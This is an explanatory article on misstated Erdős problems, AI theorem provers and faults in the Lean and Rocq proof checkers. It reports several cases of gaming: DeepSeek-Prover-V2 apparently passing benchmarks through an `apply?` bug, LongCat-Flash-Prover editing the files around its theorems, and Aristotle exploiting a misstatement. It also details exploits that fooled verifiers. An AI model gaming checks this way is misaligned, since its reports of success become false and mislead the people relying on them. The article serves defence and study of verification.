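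In the 1996 version, the same calculation falls short by a fixed amount. For the bases 3, 4 and 7 with $k=1$, it guarantees only $S\ge x-4$, but Brown's criterion requires $S\ge x-1$. This version also needs the condition on common factors. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the inequality, but without the 1s, all sums of their powers are multiples of 3.

### How people described the result

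Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev posted that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. In the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

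Bloom replied within three hours that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source, but that it was the easier of the two versions and about as hard as a competition problem. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. Bloom also doubted that 30 years without a solution meant much, since perhaps nobody had seriously tried. Terence Tao, in a comment quoted on Hacker News, classed the problem as "low-hanging fruit" that a flaw in the description had made unexpectedly easy.

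Alexeev agreed that the result needed a caveat, but admired the proof's simplicity. The harder version still seemed to be open when Alexeev wrote, and the problem's wording on Bloom's site has since changed.

Nobody can be sure that the 1997 wording was a slip. Bloom speculated that Erdős knew the easy argument and miswrote the problem. However, the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, and Bloom took this as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. Lean is no help with this question because the answer depends on what Erdős had in mind.

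*Formal Conjectures*, the paper describing the collection that the formal file came from, reports that the formal statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it.

### Smaller errors in problems 480 and 56

Problem 480 asks whether, for every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many pairs m, n with

$$|x_{m+n}-x_m|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt5\,n}.$$

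Fan Chung and Ronald Graham had already solved it. The Lean version mistakenly required m to be nonzero instead of n. When n is 0, the left side is 0, and Lean's convention for division by zero makes the right side 0 too, so every pair with n = 0 qualifies. Aristotle exploited this error to produce what Baez describes as a trivial proof.

The English statement of problem 56 was incomplete. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers from 1 to N that don't contain k + 1 pairwise coprime members. Numbers are pairwise coprime if no two of them share a factor above 1. The conjecture was that the largest such set consists of all numbers up to N divisible by at least one of the first k primes. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian disproved it in 1994 with a counterexample at k = 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize their proof, Aristotle found a counterexample with numbers as small as 2. For instance,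 if N and k are both 2, the set {1, 2} qualifies and has two members, but only one number up to 2 is divisible by 2 or 3. Requiring N to be at least the k-th prime excludes this case, and mathematicians had taken some such condition for granted. Alexeev added the missing condition and, after an off-by-one error, formalized the 1994 proof.

*Formal Conjectures* distinguishes three kinds of misformalization: errors in translation (as in problem 480), conventions that the English leaves unstated (as in problem 56), and errors in the source (probably including problem 124). At least 83% of the misformalizations that its contributors have fixed were translation errors. That share may be so high partly because translation errors are easier to find, since a Lean expert can correct one without knowing the field, while an error in the source may take a specialist to recognize.

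### Counting answers to the intended question

In the forum discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested testing an AI system on every statement in the Formal Conjectures collection and reporting the successes, the failures and the misstatements it exposed. Google DeepMind began a similar test the same day, using English statements of the problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes running Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open.

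Aletheia, which includes a verifier that judges proofs in ordinary language, put forward 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down, and specialists then examined the most promising ones. The 700 problems ended up as follows.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia put forward no answer | 488 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
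| Answer fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Answer correct, but not to the intended question | 50 |
| Answer correct, to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) therefore missed the intended question. A proof checker could have rejected the 137 flawed answers, but not these 50 if the formal statements followed the same readings.

That proviso matters because Aletheia chose many of the readings itself. Feng and colleagues had not given it the definitions on Bloom's site, and it often picked a different but legitimate meaning for a technical term, such as "complete", which has a strong and a weak sense. Someone writing a Lean statement would have had to settle the meaning first. In other cases Erdős or the website had left something out, and a formal version would probably have inherited the error. Misreading a problem often makes it trivial, so misread problems are overrepresented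 among those Aletheia solved, and the 79% does not estimate the share of listed problems that are faulty.

Only five of the 13 intended answers seemed to be new. Aletheia had found or rediscovered published solutions to the other eight problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving open problems. Feng and colleagues, who had at one point counted nine new solutions, spent the most time checking the literature and the problems' intended meaning.

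### Provers as detectors of misstatements

Alexeev argues that provers can help find every kind of misstatement, and problems 480 and 56 support the argument. By then, AlphaProof had found counterexamples that often led to changes in the problem statements on Bloom's site. A prover's success is therefore a reason to reread the statement, though the reason is weaker the more often the prover also resolves correct statements.

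Suppose that 100 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and that a prover resolves half of the wrong ones but only 1% of the correct ones. Of its 59 successes, 50 (85%) expose an error. The other 50 wrong statements remain among the 941 unresolved ones, with nothing to draw attention to them. If a stronger prover resolves 30% of the correct statements and still half of the wrong ones, only 16% of its successes expose an error, so a success alone is no longer a good reason to suspect the statement.

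Provers have resolved problems in some collections without exposing errors in the formal statements. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that uses AlphaProof, solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. People reviewed all 44 sequence results and found no misformalization, according to *OEIS Open* (2026). Successes are still rare on harder problems. Bloom chose the 68 open problems in the benchmark from Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem.

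The main weakness of this method is a statement that is wrong but still hard. Erdős problem 75, as Bloom's site listed it, includes a question about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. It asks for a graph with two properties. First, coloring its points so that no edge joins two of the same color takes ℵ₁ colors, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Second, for some constant c > 0, any n of its points include at least cn points with no edges between them.

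Aletheia labels each point with an ordered pair (x, y), where x comes before y, and joins (x, y) to (y, z). To find the unjoined set, we sort the entries at random into two boxes and keep the points whose first entry is in box one and whose second is in box two. No edge joins two of the kept points, because the entry they share would have to be in both boxes. Each point is kept with probability 1/4, so some sorting keeps at least n/4 of them.

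The rest of the proof, which concerns the number of colors, takes real set theory, and Feng and colleagues had to repair one step, so the answer did not look suspiciously easy. They learned only from outside experts that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ points, whereas Aletheia's has more. The site had accurately copied the question from a paper in which Erdős had left the condition out. If Aletheia had failed on this problem, the failure would have looked the same as a failure on a correct statement.

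The wording of problem 728, on the divisibility of factorials, was vague, and people noticed this before they declared the problem solved. The first AI solution settled one reading, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how GPT-5.2 Pro then answered a further version, which Aristotle proved in Lean. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) accordingly lists the result as an answer to a strengthened formulation, which its proponents took to be the intended question.

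### The statements behind the large proofs of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any integer n greater than 2. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents finished a Lean proof of it in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines, but the statement takes only one and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, that line was the only Lean code that people wrote. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* adds that the comparator tool confirmed that the statement matches the one already in Mathlib, and that Buzzard reviewed the proof.

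The proof also uses 29,511 theorems about far more complicated objects, such as elliptic curves and modular forms. The agents wrote these statements themselves and usually had other agents check them before work began. The reviews caught several false statements early. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma.

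Such errors could waste effort, but they could not make the final theorem false. If the agents had misdefined "modular form" but completed a valid proof, they would still have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement does not mention modular forms. The intermediate definitions matter when other people reuse the results. Someone who cites the project's version of a famous theorem about modular forms needs that statement to be correct, and comparing the project's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with Mathlib's does not check it.

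The agents' platform checked each theorem separately and assumed that any theorems cited in its proof were true, so two theorems that cited each other could in principle both have passed. A later recheck was designed to recompile everything from source and look for circular dependencies. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it passed two external checkers, comparator and nanoda. A correct statement still needs a sound checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a Lean bug that made a bogus proof of the same theorem appear checked.

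For some other results of 2026, the formal statement existed before the proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its collection already had statements of the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps, and the Hopf problem, a question about the six-dimensional sphere. When mathematicians announced solutions, others proved those statements in Lean. OpenAI did the same for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, with only technical changes to the existing statement.

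A statement written in advance cannot have been tailored to the proof, though it can still be wrong, as it was in the file for problem 124. It also defines the scope of the claim. The official prize problem on Navier–Stokes has four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two in which an external force acts on the fluid and the solution breaks down. Whether a solution can break down without one is a separate question. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published proof narrowed the claim made in the announcement, and that OpenAI will not claim the prize.

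The classification of finite simple groups also has a machine-checked proof from 2026, but its statement takes much more reading to check. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and simple groups are their basic building blocks. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, so anyone checking the statement must check the definition of every group on the list, including the 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) gives an early formal version of the statement and defines most of the sporadic groups by generators and equations.

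Trying to prove the theorem can reveal that these definitions leave out a group, but not that they are too broad. If a typing error replaces a sporadic group with a different group, the list lacks the real one, so the theorem is false and the proof attempt should fail. But if the definition of "group of Lie type", the largest family on the list, accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept the proof. In a 2024 Lean Zulip chat about this theorem, the Lean developer Johan Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs.

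## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and theorems that Lean wrongly reported as proved

In spring 2025, Lean users found correctly stated theorems whose proofs had holes in them, in files that Lean compiled without an error or a warning. The proof kernel had never received the theorems. This differs from the failure that occurs when a theorem is misstated, where Lean can correctly accept a proof of the wrong thing.

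The proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had just set a record on PutnamBench, a benchmark of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. For the evaluation, the team reused its previous prover's testing environment, which ran Lean 4.9.0, a version from the summer before.

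### How a theorem vanished without a warning

The fault involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal. People use it while they write a proof and then replace it with one of its suggestions. If no lemma finishes the goal, the tactic prints partial suggestions and fills the gap with the `sorry` placeholder, so the user doesn't get an extra error about an unfinished goal. Lean then normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

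In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` filled the gap with a "synthetic" placeholder. Lean uses these placeholders after it has reported an error, and it suppresses later messages that may only be consequences of that error. But `apply?` inserted one without reporting an error, so Lean could hide later messages even though it hadn't shown an earlier one.

When forum users "proved" a plainly false statement with `apply?` alone, Lean 4.9.0 still printed the warning. To hide the warning, the proof also had to contain an error about universes, the levels into which Lean sorts types to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. Some objects exist at every level, so when a proof mentions one, either the proof or the theorem's statement must determine the level. Otherwise, Lean reports an error and stops before it sends the theorem to the proof kernel.

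As Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, Lean would have issued the `sorry` warning only after that point. When a proof contained both mistakes, Lean therefore hid the universe error and never reached the warning. The file compiled, but the theorem was missing from the result.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the bug was fixed in Lean 4.20.0. Forum users who tried several versions saw the silent failure only in versions up to 4.12.0. In 4.15.0, the theorem appeared in the compiled file with a visible placeholder. Both accounts can be right if an earlier release stopped theorems from vanishing and 4.20.0 fixed `apply?` itself.

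### The three proofs

Problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam competition concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If some a × b submatrix consists entirely of 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. The 7-billion-parameter model's proof depends on this chain:

$$ab=\mathrm{toNat}(ab)\le\mathrm{toNat}(n)=n.$$

The function toNat turns a cardinal number, which measures the size of a possibly infinite set, into a natural number. The proof converts ab and n into cardinals and back, which changes nothing, so the inequality in the middle is the theorem itself. The only justification for that inequality is `apply?`. Cardinals exist in every universe and the proof doesn't specify which one, so it also contains the universe error.

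The rest of the proof shows only that a and b are each at most n. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows, and the claim is false without it. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s is its own 2 × 2 submatrix, so ab is 4 while n is only 2.

Problem B4 from 2007 asks for the number of pairs of polynomials that satisfy an equation. The same model's proof of it also rewrites an equation in terms of cardinals and then calls `apply?`. The version printed in the paper doesn't compile, apparently because of its indentation, so the proof is included on the list based on its resemblance to the other two.

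The miniF2F proof is for a validation problem, which is to show that n nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 add up to at least n. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the proof calls `apply?` where it should establish that inequality. The proof also misstates the inequality. It raises the product to the power 1/m, where m is a natural number, and Lean rounds that exponent down to 0 for every m above 1. The resulting statement is false for two zeros, because their average is 0 and Lean evaluates 0⁰ as 1, so no correct proof could have filled the gap.

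### How Lean users found the fault

Jiang (2025) brought the paper to the Lean forum on April 30, 2025, in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying the smaller model, pointed out that both Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute added that the proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Project Numina's checking server classified the first of the two proofs as incomplete.

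Locating the fault took another day. Auguste Poiroux ran all the released miniF2F proofs through Lean 4.9.0 and at first reported no problems, because that check also relied on Lean's messages. Pietro Monticone then noticed `apply?` in one of the files. The suspected cause was the REPL, a program that other software uses to send code to Lean and read the replies. Thomas Zhu ruled this out by compiling the file in a plain Lean 4.9.0 project, which gave no warning either. Zhu had initially doubted that the cardinals played any part, but later found that they helped trigger the fault.

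Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that it checked proofs by reading Lean's warning messages and that the new one probably did too. Patrick Massot objected when Rute called the fault a soundness bug, since that term refers to the proof kernel. He mainly blamed a pipeline that never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute replied that hardly any Lean users recheck their proofs with an outside tool.

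Lean should have shown the error, and the harness should not have treated the absence of error messages as acceptance. If the harness had had Lean print the finished theorem by name, the output would have shown that no such theorem existed.

DeepSeek's main results changed little. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked all 49 proofs from the larger model with SafeVerify, a tool that compares submitted proofs with trusted statements. All of them passed, but two proved misstated problems, and after Tsoukalas corrected the statements the score was 47 out of 657. Only one of the 439 released miniF2F proofs was affected, and it was in the validation half, so the headline score of 88.9% on the test half did not change.

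The original paper presented the smaller model's use of cardinals as a discovery. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported that this model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had not, raising their combined total from 49 to 62. According to forum users who compared the versions, the July 2025 revision acknowledges that the smaller model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The team also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its released files.

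### Evidence that training reinforced the trick

The circumstantial evidence for the smaller model is fairly strong. Ren and colleagues reported that it often used cardinals, while the larger model did not. Cardinals serve no mathematical purpose in a problem like 2005-A4. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous prover.

The smaller model's PutnamBench scores are another clue. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 11 problems when it reasoned step by step before writing a proof and 23 when it did not, although such reasoning improved its results on the paper's other four benchmarks. The 13 extra problems were all solved without reasoning. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a proof-search tool, suggests that the smaller model may have learned to exploit `apply?`. The tool bans the tactic by default.

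DeepSeek's training method would favor such a trick. The method, called GRPO, samples 32 proofs of a theorem and scores each one relative to the others. If a fraction $p$ of them pass, the standard form of GRPO gives each passing proof a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The weight is 1 if half of the 32 proofs pass and about 5.6 if only one does. A single wrongly accepted proof of a hard theorem therefore gets more reinforcement than a valid proof of an easy one.

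However, Ren and colleagues describe this stage as training for the mode with reasoning, while the extra problems came from the other mode. That mode learned mainly through expert iteration, in which the model attempts unsolved problems and the proofs that Lean accepts become training data for the next round, as would any proof that Lean accepted wrongly. The training problems included miniF2F's validation half, so the model may have trained on the faulty proof about means.

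However, `apply?` appears in only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs, which suggests that training did not strongly reinforce the trick, since a model that had fully mastered it could have "solved" nearly everything that way. The strength of the reinforcement is unknown because DeepSeek has not published how often the trick appeared at successive stages of training. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the case as an example of reward hacking, which is a fair description of the outcome but does not establish how strongly training reinforced the trick.

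It is also unclear whether the larger model used the trick. The revised paper lowered that model's count for one group of validation problems from 18 to 17, and a forum user inferred that the model had written the faulty miniF2F proof. But the original paper says the validation results accumulated throughout the training curriculum, which also used a smaller prover.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives clearer evidence about training, though for a different loophole. Its harness checked that a file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, including definitions and commands. After 100 training steps, 97.9% of the model's proofs on 1,024 training problems passed the compile check. A version trained with a repaired reward, which used a parser to check the structure of each file for forbidden additions, reached 69.8% after 96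 steps.

*NanoProof* (2026) reports a fault in the REPL itself. When software sent it a proof one tactic at a time, the REPL did not have Lean's kernel check what each tactic produced, and it accepted 12 wrong proofs that the prover found for miniF2F validation problems. The REPL now checks the whole proof term after every tactic, and NanoProof also verifies each finished proof directly in Lean.

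GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, proposed detecting such faults during training by including some statements known to be false, or a statement together with its negation. An alarm would be raised if the model "proved" a false statement, or both a statement and its negation. Rute doubted that a model would attempt an obviously false statement, so the planted ones would have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that discarding every model that triggers the alarm might select for models that exploit the checker but avoid the planted statements.

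GasStationManager also tried having language models read proofs without access to Lean. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 spotted the `apply?` gap in the miniF2F proof. But both also rejected a valid proof whose tactics were hard to follow, so a training reward based on their verdicts would have penalized some correct proofs.

### Features that widen the trusted base

Lean's developers fixed the `apply?` bug, but other ways to make an empty proof look complete rely on features that people need.

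Lean lets mathematicians declare an unproved assumption, such as the continuum hypothesis, as an axiom so that they can explore what follows from it. A harness can catch misuse of this feature by checking the report of which axioms a proof depends on and rejecting any outside Lean's standard three. This catches provers that assume their goal as an axiom and those that exploit contradictory axioms like the ones in ProverBench.

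Benchmark writers use the `sorry` placeholder for statements that have no proof yet. Lean warns about the placeholder when it compiles the file that contains it, but not when another file imports that file and cites the theorem. If a harness imports the benchmark file, a prover can cite the theorem it is supposed to prove. The axiom report shows this too.

The tactic `native_decide` is for proofs that need more computation than the proof kernel can do in reasonable time. It adds an axiom that the compiled program's answer is correct. This is risky partly because Lean lets programmers attach a faster version of a function for use in compiled code, and doesn't check that the two versions agree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that such replacements, like compiler bugs, have led to proofs of "False".

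Most uses of `native_decide` may be harmless. GasStationManager had o3 explain one of the 11 Kimina proofs that use it, and found that the proof used it only to count the members of a small set. GasStationManager adds that anyone who wants guarantees about a running program has to trust the compiler anyway. For a mathematics benchmark, banning `native_decide` has little downside, and the axiom report shows which proofs use it.

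Lean users can write their own tactics and commands, which run in the same process as the proof kernel. These programs can write directly to Lean's environment, its table of checked results, which is how Limperg planted a fake proof of "False". Eric Wieser explained in that thread that direct access lets Lean reload saved results without rechecking them. A fake entry doesn't show up in the axiom report, but rechecking the table will find it. Mario Carneiro recommended treating a proof assistant like a compiler and checking its output with a small separate program.

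Users can also change notation to make formal mathematics easier to read. In Jiang's thread, David Xu redefined the square-root sign so that it left every number unchanged, and then proved √2 = 2. The proof is valid for the altered statement, so neither an axiom report nor a recheck by the proof kernel finds anything wrong. Comparing the compiled statement with a trusted original exposes the change.

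### From axiom reports to comparator

The simplest defence is to run Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For the miniF2F proof, the command fails with "unknown constant" because the theorem doesn't exist. The harness catches this only if it requires a report that names the theorem and lists no axioms beyond the standard three. One forum user ran the command on the released miniF2F proofs, and only the one with `apply?` failed.

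The command itself can have bugs. While investigating `apply?`, Zhu found that Lean 4.19.0 could report no axioms for a theorem whose proof was just `sorry`. This again involved a universe error, but here Lean displayed the error, so a harness that also rejected files with errors would have caught it. A submission can also redefine the command to print whatever the submitter likes.

The tool lean4checker works outside the session that produced the proof. It loads the compiled file and rechecks its theorems with the proof kernel, which exposes fake entries. But Rute (2025) notes in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that lean4checker alone would have missed the `apply?` fault. The vanished theorem was not in the file, so the tool had nothing to recheck, and it had no list of the theorems that should have been there.

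SafeVerify, which GasStationManager built mostly on lean4checker, has such a list. It compares the compiled submission with a trusted compiled file that states the theorems with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Each theorem in the trusted file must appear in the submission with exactly the same statement, and its proof may use only the standard axioms. GasStationManager adapted the tool to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it overnight on DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs. SafeVerify rejected the faulty proof, reporting that the theorem was "not found in submission". One other proof failed to finish compiling, but passed on a computer with more memory.

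| Fault | Axiom report | lean4checker alone | SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem dropped through the `apply?` fault | Caught if the harness rejects "unknown constant" | Missed | Caught |
| Added axiom, or `sorry` in an imported file | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Fake entry in the environment | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Redefined notation | Missed | Missed | Caught |

An autograder that Rob Lewis wrote to compare students' proofs with a reference file also rejected a demonstration of the `apply?` fault. Under Lean 4.9.0 it reported that the theorem was missing, and under 4.15.0 that the proof contained `sorry`.

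Comparator makes a similar comparison but builds the submission in a sandbox. Lean code can run operating-system commands as it compiles, so without a sandbox a submission could in principle tamper with the program checking it.

Comparator would probably catch the `apply?` fault, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not address this fault, which they say "operated below the tactic layer". A dropped theorem leaves comparator with no proof to export and nothing to match against the trusted statement, so the comparison should fail, as it did in SafeVerify. This is an inference from comparator's design. A direct test would need a version of comparator adapted to Lean 4.9.0, which predates the tool. Comparator has other limits, and it did not catch a bug behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

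### A string function with two answers

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published another Lean fault outside the proof kernel, the one that allowed its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string. Like many Lean functions, it has a logical definition, which Lean uses in proofs about the function, and compiled code, which runs faster.

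The logical definition and the compiled code gave different results for a one-byte piece of a string at an extremely large position. The logical definition gave the empty string, since the position was past the end of the text, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, and `native_decide` could prove that it contained text. Any statement can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

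Lean's editor showed blue check marks next to the result, but the axiom report listed the three standard axioms plus a fourth that `native_decide` adds. A harness that allows only the standard three would have rejected the proof. The genuine proof by Claude agents uses only those three, so this fault does not affect it. A soundness bug in the proof kernel would be harder to notice because it could leave the axiom report unchanged.

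Trail of Bits found the fault while testing a new code-review procedure with GPT-5.6. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety part about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it about three hours after the report. The disagreement between the two versions of the function took five days to fix. Every stable release up to 4.33.1 has the fault, so anyone who relies on an untrusted proof that uses `native_decide` should recheck it in Lean 4.34.0 or later.

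## AI searches for soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean

The faults in `apply?` and in the string function lay outside Lean's proof kernel. In early 2026, Tristan Stérin used AI to search for bugs in proof kernels. Stérin founded the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that solved a well-known problem about small programs and checked the proof in Rocq, then called Coq. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received expert tips and lists of past bugs, and tried to prove "False", a statement that should have no proof.

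The AI searches found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and two in nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. They found no proof of False that Lean's official kernel would accept.

### Rocq's guard checker

Two of the seven are probably the flaws in Rocq's guard checker that VulnCheck, a security company, credits to Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. The guard checker is the part of Rocq's proof kernel that ensures recursive definitions terminate. It requires each recursive call to receive a structurally smaller argument, such as n where the original call had n + 1. Without this rule, a user could define f(n) as f(n) + 1 and then prove False, because no natural number equals its own successor.

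VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a bug in how the guard checker handled functions that call each other inside a larger recursive function. Parameters that stay the same from call to call are "uniform", and the checker lets them keep the "smaller" status they had in the larger function. To find uniform parameters, it examined only the calls a function makes to itself. Two functions that call only each other make no such calls, so the checker classed all their parameters as uniform, even one that grew with each call. The larger function could then call itself on the grown value and never finish. Rocq's report of assumptions, its counterpart to Lean's axiom report, showed nothing unusual.

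In the other flaw, a recursive function passes itself to a second recursive function, which applies it to a value that isn't smaller. If the second function is an ordinary definition, the guard checker unfolds it and detects the forbidden call. According to VulnCheck, the checker did not follow calls made through a recursive function's arguments. Every version before 9.2.0 has this flaw.

Seven soundness bugs is a lot compared with the earlier rate of about one a year, although that rate depends on which bugs are counted. Coq's own list, *critical-bugs.md*, has more than 50 entries from version 8.0 (2004) to version 8.20 (2024). That is more than two a year, but the list also includes memory errors and faults in how Coq reports assumptions. Version 9.1, from September 2025, fixed three inconsistencies in the guard checker alone, according to the Rocq Prover changelog. Stérin's agents were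 therefore searching code in which people had recently found similar faults, and a list of past bugs would have pointed them there.

The agents found seven bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official proof kernel, but these counts are not directly comparable because the agents got more precise tips for Rocq. Unlike Rocq's, Lean's proof kernel has no guard checker, because Lean translates recursive definitions into more basic operations, called recursors, before the kernel receives them. This removes one place where bugs can occur, but the kernel must still handle recursors correctly.

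### De Moura's case for several small proof kernels

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued in March 2026 that proof checking can withstand such searches. A proof checker can be small enough for one person to read in full and for other people to write their own versions from scratch. Nanoda, for example, has fewer than 5,000 lines. A bogus proof then has to get past all of these checkers. Each fix also brings a proof kernel nearer to correctness, because the rules it implements are meant to stay the same, whereas most software keeps gaining features.

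The argument is stronger for proofs than for most programs, because a finished proof term is a fixed object that anyone can recheck. After a bug is fixed, people can recheck all the old proofs they care about. On this view, it is progress when an AI finds a bug and someone reports it.

A second proof kernel helps more if its faults are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each of three kernels accepts one invalid proof in 100. If their faults are unrelated, one invalid proof in a million will get past all three. If all three share a tenth of their faults, about one in a thousand will, and adding a fourth kernel with the same shared faults would barely lower that rate.

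Disagreement between two independent proof kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, according to a talk on Lean's website (Lean, 2026). Users benefit only if they run more than one kernel, and comparator uses the nanoda kernel only if the user has installed it and switched the option on (Reservoir).

### How the Lean Kernel Arena tests proof kernels

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. Each of its tests is a text file that contains an exported proof and everything the proof depends on. The format gives every piece of an expression its own numbered entry. In the arena's forum thread, Hanson pointed out that a basic fact about adding natural numbers takes up 572 lines when exported, although its proof fits on one line in Lean.

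Most tests in the Lean Kernel Arena have an expected verdict, either accept or reject. A proof kernel may also decline a test that uses a feature it does not support, and the arena counts crashes and timeouts as declining. It ranks kernels first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by how fast they check Mathlib. In late November 2026, the official kernel needed about 34 minutes of computing time to check Mathlib, nanoda 16 minutes, and the fastest entry about one minute.

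Thirty of the tests have no expected verdict because Lean's logic has no complete specification. Breitner noted that anyone writing a new proof kernel has little to rely on except the behavior of the official one. For example, nanoda at first accepted "theorems" whose statements weren't propositions. This could not lead to a proof of False, but the official kernel rejected such theorems, so Bailey added the check within an hour.

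Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* checks for a serious bug found in nanoda. When a user defines a type, Lean generates a recursor for it, with rules for computing functions on that type. The exported file includes these rules, and a proof kernel must derive them again and compare the two versions. Nanoda compared the imported rules with themselves instead, so any rules would pass.

The test file contains a false rule for the natural numbers, under which a function's value at n + 1 is always its value at 0. Applied to addition, the rule makes 0 + (n + 1) equal to 0 + 0, which is 0, for every n. But for specific numbers, proof kernels use fast built-in arithmetic, which gives 0 + 1 = 1, so setting n to 0 yields 0 = 1. Nanoda accepted a proof of False based on such a conflict until Bailey fixed the bug.

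The arena had only five proof kernels in February 2026, and some of the 36 entries in late November were variants of the same program. The entries' mistakes are not independent. Six entries accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns nested inductive types. (A nested type contains itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees.) Judging by their names, the six come from four projects, and they are written in five programming languages. Writing a proof kernel in a new language evidently doesn't prevent its author from making the same mistake about a difficult rule. The established proof kernels all rejected the proof.

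### Two bugs that required running code inside Lean

On January 4, 2026, James Hanson posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem on the Lean forum. The post, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), disguised the negative number −2³² as a natural number, using a feature that lets unsafe code treat one kind of data as another. A metaprogram (code that runs while Lean compiles a file) then placed this malformed number in a declaration and sent the declaration to the proof kernel.

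The proof kernel uses built-in routines to compare natural numbers, and these routines assume well-formed input. Under these routines, the malformed number was neither at most 2⁶³ − 1 nor greater than 2⁶³ − 1. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction. The axiom report listed a single axiom, which is one of Lean's standard ones.

Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof because they load Lean's compiled files directly into memory, which preserved the malformed number. Comparator rejected the proof because it first exports everything as text. The export turned the malformed number into 4,294,967,296, an ordinary number below 2⁶³, which made the first of the two claims false.

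GasStationManager repaired SafeVerify less than six hours after Hanson's post. The tool was supposed to forbid unsafe definitions, but it looked for them only after a step that silently drops them. The repair moved the check before that step.

This blocks Hanson's route but probably not every similar one. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, replied that the natural numbers were incidental and that an attacker could craft a compiled file with other malformed objects. GasStationManager thought the proof kernel should handle bad numbers safely. Böving answered that the kernel is fast partly because it assumes well-formed data, and that it cannot guard every memory access. Böving considered the only consistent defense to be not loading compiled files from people one doesn't trust, and expected Rocq to have the same weakness.

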